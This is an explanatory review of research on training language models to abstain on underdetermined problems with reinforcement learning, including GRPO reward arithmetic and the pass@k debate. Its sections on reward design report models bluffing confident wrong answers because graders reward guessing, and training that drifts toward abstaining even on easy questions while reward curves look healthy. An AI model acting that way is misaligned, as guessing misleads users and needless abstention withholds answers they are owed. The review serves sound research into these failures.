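# Whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model to abstain, or only amplify abstention the base model already shows

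## Abstention, underdetermined problems and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A language model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer because none is warranted. Many papers call this "refusal", but that word also covers turning down harmful requests, which is a different subject. Some questions call for abstention because they leave out necessary information. For example, a school problem might say that James runs three 60-metre sprints on each of three days a week, and ask how many metres he runs in a week. The answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540. If the sprint length is removed, James might run 180 metres a week, or 540, or 900, and there is no way to tell which from the text. A reliable model should answer 540 to the first version and reply to the second that the sprint length is missing.

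Suppose a model almost always produces a number instead of giving that second reply. Reinforcement learning, which rewards some of a model's own responses over others, could plausibly make a rare abstention common. It is much less clear whether it can create abstention in a model that shows next to none. This question is part of a wider dispute over whether such training adds abilities to a model or only brings out those it already has.

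The sprint problem comes from *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which took solvable questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and made them unanswerable by removing one necessary number. The paper defines a missing-premise problem using F(P, Q), the set of answers to the question Q that the premises P logically entail. F must have exactly one member with all the premises in place and some other number of members once one premise is removed. For James, F is {540} before the deletion and empty after it. The problem is then underdetermined, meaning that the remaining text is compatible with many answers but entails none of them.

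Contradictory problems also lack a single valid answer, but they differ from underdetermined ones in that no answer works. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses contradictory problems as its unsolvable items, such as a maze with an obstacle at a junction that every route must use, or a set of numbers that no arithmetic turns into 24. The solver can prove that these have no solution. When the sprint length is missing, the solver has to notice instead that too many answers fit. Success on one kind of problem need not carry over to the other.

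### Three reasons to abstain

The deleted sprint length illustrates the first reason to abstain, which is that the problem is underdetermined. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing abstention, includes a case with more at stake. An owner reports that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for her dog and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. The question would be easy if the weight were given.

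A model may also face a question that has an answer it does not know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Adding detail to the question would not help much, but a model with better recall or a search engine would answer it.

Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish questions that nobody can answer from underspecified ones, which more detail would make answerable. The question of where all the aliens live, from an older test set called SelfAware, stays unanswerable however much detail the asker adds.

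The difference between the first two reasons matters for training. The sprint problem is underdetermined because of its text alone, so one label is right for every model, but whether a model can reliably answer a birthday question depends on the model and can change during training. Peng and colleagues argue that earlier work on teaching models to abstain conflates the two reasons, and they have their models use separate tags for unsolvable problems and problems beyond the model's capacity.

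Most experiments do not distinguish abstaining because the model doesn't know the answer from abstaining because the question doesn't determine one. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, added an "I don't know" option to multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Every question has a correct answer, so abstention there can only mean lack of knowledge. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, trained on 656 factual questions that all have answers, many of them beyond the model's knowledge, and then tested on AbstentionBench, where many questions lack information or rest on a false premise. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, come closer to testing the second reason. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite competition mathematics problems so that key information is missing, vague or absurd. But they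 also told their models to reply "I don't know" when they did not know the answer, so the models used the same phrase for both reasons.

Underdetermined problems are the main concern here because abstention is the correct response to them and a grader can in principle check it. But even the labels on these problems contain errors. Two members of Shi's team reviewed a sample of the problems rewritten by o3-mini and judged about 87% to be properly unanswerable. Their agreement with each other was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 1 is perfect agreement). If the sample is representative, roughly one in eight abstentions on that training data is wrongly rewarded.

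Measuring abstention requires two rates. The abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and the false abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything scores 100% on both, so it would look perfect if judged by the abstention rate alone.

### From pretraining to verifiable rewards

Developers train language models in stages, and each stage can affect abstention differently. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this training leads to errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays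 wrong. People write "I don't know" and "you haven't told me the length", so a base model gives such sentences some probability after a question, though that probability may be tiny.

Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate written example responses, mostly so that it follows instructions. The examples can include responses the model would never have produced on its own, such as abstentions. Many pipelines then add a round of preference tuning, in which the model learns from judgements about which of two responses is better.

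In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples its own answers to a question instead of imitating supplied text. An automatic check, such as comparison with a reference value of 540, assigns each answer a reward. Training then raises the probability of the responses that scored well, so it can reinforce only responses that appear in the samples.

Some papers in this literature use "base model" for models that have already been instruction-tuned. Jha and colleagues use it in their tables for Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, and Pan and colleagues use it for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "Starting model" is a safer name for these. Shi and colleagues did train two models that had not had general instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, alongside two that had. If a starting model occasionally abstains, the behavior may come from pretraining or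 from SFT examples, and with an instruction-tuned model it is usually impossible to tell which.

### One GRPO step

Most of the experiments on abstention use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), though Shi and colleagues use an older one, PPO. A GRPO step on a single question works as follows.

The model samples a group of G responses; Jha and Pan both use eight. The check gives each response a reward. The algorithm subtracts the mean reward of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives each response its advantage:

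advantage of response i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

It then updates the model's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule keeps each update small. Many versions also add a penalty, called the KL term, for drifting away from the starting model.

Suppose the sprint problem is given without the length, and a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention 0. If seven of the eight responses invent a number and one says that the length is missing, the mean reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The abstention gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each invented number gets about −0.38, so this step strongly reinforces abstaining. If all eight responses invent a number, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns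 nothing from the question.

Because of the division, the abstention's advantage would still have been 2.65 if it had earned 0.3 or −0.5 in that group. When a group has only two distinct rewards, changing their values doesn't change the normalised values as long as the same reward stays higher.

With the missing length restored, the problem has a correct answer, 540. In a group of eight responses, five give that answer, two are wrong and one abstains. Under right-or-wrong grading (1 for correct, 0 for anything else), the wrong answers and the abstention all get an advantage of −1.29, so the training step discourages them equally. If wrong answers earn −1 and abstentions 0, the abstention gets −0.44 and each wrong answer −1.60. *TruthRL* (2025) uses this second reward scheme. Under it, groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions push the model towards abstaining, while groups with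 an abstention and at least one correct answer can push against it.

If a right-or-wrong grader accepts no definite answer to the underdetermined version of a problem, every response to that version earns 0, including abstention, so training on it doesn't directly change how often the model abstains. Training on the solvable version can still reduce abstention on the underdetermined one. The same parameters produce the responses to both, so a model that learns to stop abstaining on solvable problems may well stop on underdetermined ones too.

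### When abstaining pays

Suppose a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, which makes this a ternary reward. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. Answering then earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

and abstaining earns r for certain. Abstaining pays when r > 2p − 1, that is, when

p < (1 + r)/2.

Jha and colleagues compared four values of r in the runs that used reinforcement learning alone on the medical questions. The last column of the table converts each value to the penalty for a wrong answer that would give the same threshold if a correct answer scored 1 and an abstention scored 0.

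| Reward for abstaining, r | Abstaining pays when the chance of being right is below | Equivalent fine for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0.33 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 0.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 1.86 |

Question format matters when interpreting the first row. The medical questions have four substantive options, so a blind guess is right about 25% of the time, and at r = −0.5 even a model with no idea of the answer gains nothing by abstaining. A blind guess on an open-ended mathematics problem is almost never right, so the same reward favours abstention when the model doesn't know the answer.

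Kalai and colleagues propose including in each question an instruction to answer only if confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0, so answering has a positive expected score exactly when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. A designer can get the same rule by scoring correct answers 1 and mistakes −1, and setting the abstention reward to r = 2t − 1.

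Right-or-wrong grading has no penalty for wrong answers. A correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, so a model with probability p of being right earns p on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Guessing is therefore never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues use this argument to explain why models still bluff after post-training: developers tune them for tests that are graded this way. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gives some. Their result assumes that at least one definite answer is correct. On an underdetermined problem, if the grader correctly marks every definite answer wrong, guessing and abstaining both earn 0, so the grading gives no incentive for either.

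A ternary reward breaks the tie. No definite answer to the underdetermined sprint problem can count as correct, so p is 0 and abstaining gives a higher reward than answering for any r above −1. The exact value of r would hardly matter if a model could always tell underdetermined problems from solvable ones. When it cannot, p becomes an average over the problems it cannot tell apart. Suppose a tenth of the problems are underdetermined and the model solves 70% of the others. If it cannot distinguish them at all, its chance of being right is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, and at r = 0 answering everything gives the highest expected reward.

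Some researchers make the reward for abstaining depend on whether the question is answerable. Shi and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem, 1 for an abstention on an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, do the same in the part of their reward that grades the outcome, except that abstaining on an answerable problem scores −1. For a model that solves 70% of comparable solvable problems, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering once the chance that the problem is underdetermined passes about 41% under Shi's reward, 63% under Gu's, and 29% under a ternary reward with r = 0.

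The rewards differ more on problems that are clearly solvable but hard. A model with a 30% chance of solving such a problem should abstain under the ternary reward at r = 0, but guess under Shi's and Gu's. The ternary reward therefore favors abstaining both when the model doesn't know the answer and when the problem lacks information. Shi's and Gu's rewards favor it only when information is missing, so they better isolate abstention on underdetermined problems, provided the problems are labelled correctly.

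### Where the formula can fail

The threshold describes what a perfectly rational test-taker would do, but training adjusts parameters step by step and may lead to different behaviour. Within one group, GRPO follows the formula, giving an abstention a positive advantage exactly when the share of correct answers among the group's attempts is below (1 + r)/2. The combined updates from many groups can depart from it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that already abstains so often that a group rarely contains more than one answer. In a group of eight, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and a lone wrong one gets −2.65, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose the penalty is 4.5, which should put the threshold at 82%, and the model is right 70% of the time. Answering loses 0.65 points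 on average, so the model should abstain. But seven in ten lone answers are correct, and the positive and negative advantages are equal in size, so training moves the model towards answering, as it would at any accuracy above an effective threshold of 50%.

Che and colleagues also describe a drift in the opposite direction, towards abstaining on everything. Training changes how often a model answers with a strength proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering, so its effect vanishes as a approaches 0. The KL term, which should pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour, weakens by the same factor. If answering everything loses points on average and the same few parameters govern the decision to answer across many questions, learning to abstain on hard questions can make the model abstain on easy ones too, and training can then do little to reverse this. The average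 reward rises towards zero throughout, so the training curve looks healthy.

Their proof covers simplified policies, and they note that an ordinary transformer does not meet its conditions. The support for real language models therefore comes from training runs at two sizes, with a single run at the larger. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, give some independent reason for caution about the formula. When they retrained with TruthRL's method under different abstention rewards, the share of factual questions that the model answered barely changed.

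The factor a(1 − a) is just as small when a is close to 1, where a model that almost never abstains starts.

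## The pass@k dispute: does reinforcement learning extend a model or sharpen it?

Researchers have argued since 2025 over whether RLVR adds abilities to a model, mostly using evidence from mathematics and programming problems. Some hold that RLVR only sharpens a model, by raising the frequency of correct responses it already samples. Others hold that RLVR can also expand a model, so that it solves problems on which the starting model fails even with very many attempts. An ordinary test score can't settle the dispute, because either effect could raise it from 10% to 40% correct.

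### Counting success over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a problem it solves once in 100 attempts, pass@1 is 1% but pass@256 is about 92%. Pass@k at a large k therefore indicates whether a model can solve a problem at all, even if it rarely does.

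Since nobody knows p exactly, researchers sample n responses (at least k of them), count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k responses that contain no correct one. With 2 correct responses out of 10 and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible sets contain neither, so pass@5 is about 78%. Pass@1 is only 20%. A benchmark score is the average over all its problems.

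Sharpening can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. For example, suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves one on 10% of its attempts and the other on 5%. Training raises its success rate on the easier problem to 90% but lowers it to zero on the harder one. Pass@1 rises from 7.5% to 45%, while pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern across many models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used true base models, namely several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 to 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each model with a version that other groups had trained with RLVR, using six benchmarks that ranged from grade-school problems to AIME, an American competition exam. They drew up to 128 or 1,024 responses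 per problem, depending on the benchmark. For programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already received further training after pretraining.

The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but their base models matched and usually overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

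Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, again a true base model, on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
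| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became about four times as reliable on the training problems, but the range of problems it could solve shrank slightly, by about 43 problems on the test set. This loss doesn't always happen. In a comparison of six training algorithms, pass@256 on the test problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three of the six finished slightly above the base model.

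The problems that the trained models solved were also mostly ones that the base models could solve. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23, and the trained version solved 19 of those and no others. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They conclude that pretraining guides what the model samples so strongly that RLVR stays within the base model's limits.

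Distillation, a form of SFT in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, had a different effect. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat its base model at every k tested. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found an internal difference that may be related in another base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. After SFT, the model used many new attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text), but after GRPO it used few new ones. They take this to mean that GRPO mostly reuses existing pathways, though a small internal change could still produce a new ability.

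Later work has repeated the crossing, sometimes on little evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RLVR raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Judging by its name, the starting model is the post-trained release, not the base version. Both pass@64 scores are consistent with a set of 30 problems, in which case the drop would be a single problem. This is weak evidence for the unqualified conclusion that RLVR "does not expand" a model.

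*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the starting model solves only occasionally. Training is unlikely to remove the ability to solve a problem that the model gets right on nearly every attempt, and the model has no ability to lose on problems it never solves. The paper proposes a training method that protects the occasional successes, but does not claim that the method finds new kinds of solution.

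### Right answers from wrong reasoning

One objection is that pass@k counts correct answers even when the reasoning is wrong. Given 1,000 attempts at a problem whose answer is a whole number, a model may well reach the correct answer by luck. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It uses the same formula as pass@k, but c counts only responses whose answer and reasoning are both correct.

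Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a true base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another group had trained from it using a variant of GRPO. A smaller language model judged each chain of thought several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 exam is the better test because its problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The models differed little on the easier MATH-500 and AMC23 benchmarks, since the base model soon found valid solutions itself. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

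Yue and colleagues anticipated the problem and checked some of the reasoning by hand. Among the AIME 2024 problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model rarely solved, they found at least one valid chain of thought for five of the six they could judge. But one of the responses they print as correct contains the kind of error that worries Wen and colleagues. The problem asks how many of a town's residents own all four of certain items. The model adds the ownership counts and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73.

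Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the chance that incorrect reasoning does, and q the share of responses with correct reasoning. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage of a response with correct reasoning is

(1 − q)(α − β) / σ

and that of a response with incorrect reasoning is −q(α − β) / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is 0.9, β is 0.3 and a fifth of the responses reason correctly, these come to about +0.97 and −0.24. Training therefore favours correct reasoning even though the grader never looks at it.

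The theorem describes a kind of sharpening that favours good reasoning over lucky answers. It doesn't show that RLVR can create correct reasoning, because if q is zero, no response receives the positive advantage. The case for expansion rests on the measured gap on AIME, which comes from one trained model and depends on an automatic judge that makes mistakes.

### Training for longer, on more kinds of task

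Another reply is that earlier experiments stopped too soon and trained on too few kinds of problem. Liu, Diao and colleagues made this argument in *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, and reported that a model trained for a long time on varied tasks could solve problems the starting model could not.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipe. Training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that was not a true base model because it had already learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. The researchers used GRPO with several additions to stop the model settling too early on a narrow range of responses. One of these, dynamic sampling, discards groups in which every response earns the same reward. The researchers kept the KL penalty but from time to time replaced the reference model with the current one, so the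 penalty no longer pulled the model all the way back to its starting point.

Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's authors, then tested the claim problem by problem. They sampled the starting and trained models with equal budgets, in most cases between 1,024 and 16,384 responses per problem, and sorted the problems by which model had solved them at least once. For the second version of ProRL the counts were:

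- 2,388 problems solved by both models
- 48 solved only by the trained model
- 175 solved only by the starting model
- 793 solved by neither

Only 9 of the 48 gains were in mathematics, and the rest were in areas such as logic puzzles, programming and science. The researchers made eight such comparisons, covering several other trained models, and losses outnumbered gains in all of them.

Results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version of ProRL was right 96% of the time on a single attempt, against 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Reinforcement learning sharpened the model on this task, and the gain was very useful. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% on one attempt, against 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% against 40%. On three other tasks, including colouring graphs with 20 vertices,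 ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tested, which makes these tasks the best candidates for expansion.

No finite number of samples can prove that a model is unable to solve a problem. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so in practice we can only test whether it finds a solution within a feasible number of samples. A model with a 1 in 4,096 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 4,096 attempts about 37% of the time. Comparing two identical models would therefore show a few apparent gains and losses by chance, but in roughly equal numbers. Chance alone can't explain 175 losses against 48 gains, though it may account for some of the 48.

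Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning. The number of problems it solved within 256 attempts held steady or rose on all six mathematics benchmarks after SFT, but fell on four of them after reinforcement learning. On Minerva, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems on a single attempt (41% against 36%), while the SFT model solved more within 256 attempts (67% against 55%). This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that imitation can broaden the range of problems a model solves.

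### Building new procedures from old steps

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning extends a model comes from small artificial tasks. With a commercial or open model, nobody can be sure that a method was missing from the pretraining text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small model on text they had generated.

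The model learned rules for replacing strings of letters, such as "dff becomes b", and saw them applied one at a time. In the reinforcement learning stage, it had to reduce a long string to a single letter and earned a reward only if that letter was right. It also had to finish within 256 tokens, which is too few to solve the hardest problems by applying one rule at a time.

The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After GRPO, the model solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into shortcuts. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it could turn "bae" directly into "a". For the first 5,000 or so training iterations, it mainly got better at single steps, so a run stopped early would have shown only sharpening. Shortcuts then spread, and by about iteration 12,500 the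 model used them more often than single steps.

A model cannot learn directly from problems on which every attempt fails. But most of the training problems were easy enough to solve one rule at a time, and the two hardest test groups were harder than anything in training. The model apparently discovered the shortcuts on problems where it could already earn rewards, then applied them to harder ones. This gives RLVR a way to extend a model to problems on which it had never sampled a success.

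The token limit weakens the result, because the pretrained model had already learned every rule it needed and might have solved the hard problems slowly with more tokens. Still, Abdulsalam and colleagues found much the same when they trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logical circuits. After training, the model produced short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before.

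*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) helps to explain when this happens. All of its starting models had been through SFT. When SFT had taught the component skills well but not their combination, the RL-trained model kept its lead as attempts rose to 512. When SFT had already included the combined task, the starting model caught up within 32 attempts. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) calls pass@k too coarse because it does not, on its own, show which skills have changed.

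### Supplying a signal where every attempt fails

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out to make GRPO work on hard mathematics problems where every response in a group fails. Each round of their method has three stages:

1. They sample the current model up to 256 times on each training problem to find those it solves rarely or never.
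2. They choose 20 problems near that limit, half of them unsolved, and have a stronger model write solutions. The student learns from these through a short period of SFT.
3. They run ordinary GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include both hard ones and enough that the model can sometimes solve.

Each of five starting models went through three rounds of the method. Only Qwen2.5-7B was a base model; the other four, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already been post-trained. The method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts, the method turned 226 into successes. It also turned 38 earlier successes into failures.

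This suggests that very few examples can be enough for reinforcement learning to build on. It does not show that reinforcement learning expands a model by itself, because the teacher's solutions add the kind of outside material that had already broadened models in the distillation experiments, and the main comparison includes no run with those solutions alone.

Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. With one attempt per problem, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems and only 15% of MATH500. Yet Wen and colleagues had considered the same model strong enough to judge other models' solutions to AIME problems. A tight limit on response length or a strict answer format could produce such scores. If so, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer in the required form rather than from learning new mathematics.

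### What the starting model contributes

By 2026, some researchers had stopped looking for one answer for every model. Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the effect of RLVR depends on whether the starting model ever samples a complete solution within a realistic budget, and whether it can carry out each component step when given that step on its own.

If a model can perform the steps of a task and combine them, Qu expects reinforcement learning to make its solutions more reliable. If it lacks some of the steps, it needs further teaching before reinforcement learning can help much. The disputed case is a model that knows all the steps but almost never combines them. Qu tested this with artificial tasks on three small language models. Some models that performed every step reliably still failed to improve, because they never sampled a complete solution during training. A modest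 amount of supervised practice in combining the steps was enough to make reinforcement learning work.

Qu's account is consistent with most of the conflicting results. Yue and colleagues found sharpening on mathematics, where the base models already produced many complete solutions, while Abdulsalam and colleagues found expansion in a model that knew the steps and earned rewards on easier problems. Qu also cites Bansal and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning raised pass@k at large k when applied directly to unfinished pretraining checkpoints, but mainly sharpened models that had gone through SFT first.

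The evidence therefore suggests that RLVR usually sharpens models on ordinary benchmarks, with real but limited exceptions. Much of this evidence comes from Qwen models, whose response to RLVR may not be typical. No one has shown RLVR extending a model that lacked the component steps and received no outside examples.

### Predictions for abstention

Success at abstaining should be counted differently from success at solving a mathematics problem, because a model might say "I don't know" once in 1,000 responses for no good reason. Pass@k on that phrase would therefore overstate the model's ability. The relevant ability is accurate abstention, which means abstaining on underdetermined problems while still answering solvable ones. The best evidence of it is justified abstention, where the response also states what is missing or why no answer follows.

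With success defined in this way, the two views make different predictions.

| Experiment | If RLVR only sharpens | If RLVR can expand |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same training to models that abstain at different rates | The gain depends on the starting rate, and training fails when that rate is near zero | Accurate abstention can appear even when the starting rate is near zero |
| Sample the starting model many times on underdetermined problems | Some responses already abstain and correctly say what is missing | Even a very large sample contains no such responses on problems where the trained model gives them |
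| Tell the starting model that a problem may lack information | It separates underdetermined from solvable problems about as well as the trained model does | It remains clearly worse than the trained model at separating them |

A higher abstention rate alone wouldn't support expansion. Suppose training raises a model's abstention rate on underdetermined problems from 2% to 80%. If one extra sentence in the prompt would have done the same without more false abstentions, training has only changed the model's default behaviour. To show expansion, the trained model would have to do something that neither many samples nor a good prompt could get from it before training. A better prompt might still exist, so a convincing test would have to try several.

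A failed run is also ambiguous, because both sides expect that a model that never abstains during training won't learn to. A more informative experiment would include easier underdetermined problems, such as one with an obviously missing number, on which the model sometimes abstains. Under the expansion view, the model might learn from these problems to check whether it has enough information, then apply that check to harder problems on which it had never abstained.

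Qu's results also suggest that a model may be able to name the missing sprint length when asked what information is absent, and to write "this cannot be determined" when told to, yet never do both unprompted while solving a problem. Reinforcement learning alone would then probably fail, but it might succeed if the model were first trained on a few supervised examples that show the whole response.

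## What it means for abstention to be absent, and when a reward can reach it

A model described as never abstaining may be unable to abstain, may do so too rarely for training to sample it, may do so only under a different prompt, or may say "I don't know" regardless of whether the question has an answer. The prospects for reinforcement learning differ in each case.

A language model normally gives "I don't know" some probability because, as Wu and colleagues note, the softmax function that turns token scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero for a finite score. One exception is *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which adds a special abstention token to the vocabulary. The reference model gives this token zero probability because its own vocabulary lacks it. Sampling settings can also create zeros. In top-p sampling, the sampler keeps only the most probable tokens that together make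 up a set share of the probability, perhaps 95%, and discards the rest. If the first token of every abstention is discarded, no abstention will appear in training.

In most cases "never" means that no abstention turned up in the samples, which only puts an upper limit on the true rate. Cai and colleagues calculate that zero successes in 256 attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 1.2%. Wu and colleagues put the limit at 0.037% for zero successes in 8,192 attempts. At a rate of 1.2%, about one in eleven groups of eight responses would contain an abstention, so a model that never abstained in 256 samples might still learn to abstain.

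The prompt can make a much bigger difference. Che and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, questions it could answer. It answered 91% of them under an ordinary prompt but only 51% when the prompt offered the option of abstaining. Question format may matter too. Jha and colleagues found that Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, chose "I don't know" for 6.6% of medical questions when it was listed among the options, but for only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems. Both prompts included an instruction to answer only if certain, though the subject changed along with the format. To predict what a training run will sample, researchers need to measure the abstention rate with the prompt the run will use.

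The Qwen result also shows that a model can abstain often, but on questions it could have answered. Suppose a model says "I don't know" to 30% of underdetermined problems and 30% of solvable ones. Training will sample plenty of abstentions, and a suitable reward will favour them only on the underdetermined problems. But the model can learn to treat the two kinds differently only if it already processes them differently, or comes to do so during training. Otherwise any change in its abstention rate will be the same for both kinds.

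### How often training samples an abstention

If a model abstains with probability p on each response, the chance that a group of G responses contains at least one abstention is

1 − (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Abstention probability, p | Groups with at least one abstention | Expected number in 8,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.24% | 19 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 618 |
| 0.094 | 55% | 4,368 |

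Granite's abstention rate on the mathematics problems is the lowest. At that rate, one pass through the roughly 8,000 examples that Jha and colleagues trained on would produce about 19 groups containing an abstention to reward or discourage. A model that abstained 9.4% of the time would produce more than 200 times as many such groups from the same data.

Larger groups help only in proportion to the number of responses sampled. At p = 0.0003, groups of 64 would contain an abstention 1.9% of the time, and groups would need about 2,300 responses to reach an even chance. Dynamic sampling doesn't solve the problem either. On underdetermined problems, it would discard about 416 groups with equal rewards for each one it kept. Che and colleagues prove that such filtering leaves the average reward-driven change per sampled response unchanged. Each training step becomes more useful but requires proportionally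 more samples.

The table assumes that p is the same for every prompt, but an average can hide large differences between prompts. If a model always abstains on 9.4% of prompts and never on the others, its average rate is 9.4%, but no group contains both an abstention and an answer, so training never compares the two. The rate should therefore be measured for each prompt where possible.

Some of the 19 groups might also discourage abstention. Granite solved about 46% of its mathematics problems, all of which have answers. With an abstention reward of −0.25, an abstention gets a positive advantage only if fewer than 37.5% of the group's attempts are correct. Properly labelled underdetermined problems can't discourage abstention in this way, because no attempt at them is correct.

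### Why a larger reward cannot replace sampling

If abstentions are too rare, a designer might try to compensate by paying more for them. GRPO's normalisation prevents this. Suppose m of the G responses in a group abstain, the others all give wrong answers, and an abstention earns d more than a wrong answer. The mean reward is then dm/G above the reward for a wrong answer, and the standard deviation is d√(m(G − m))/G. The advantage of each abstention is

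(d − dm/G) / (d√(m(G − m))/G) = √((G − m)/m)

The reward gap d cancels. For a lone abstention among eight responses, the result is √7, or about 2.65, as in the earlier sprint example, whether the abstention earns 0.1 or 1,000 more than a wrong answer. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G, gives 2.47, again for any d.) If no response in the group abstains, a larger reward for abstention doesn't change any of the group's rewards.

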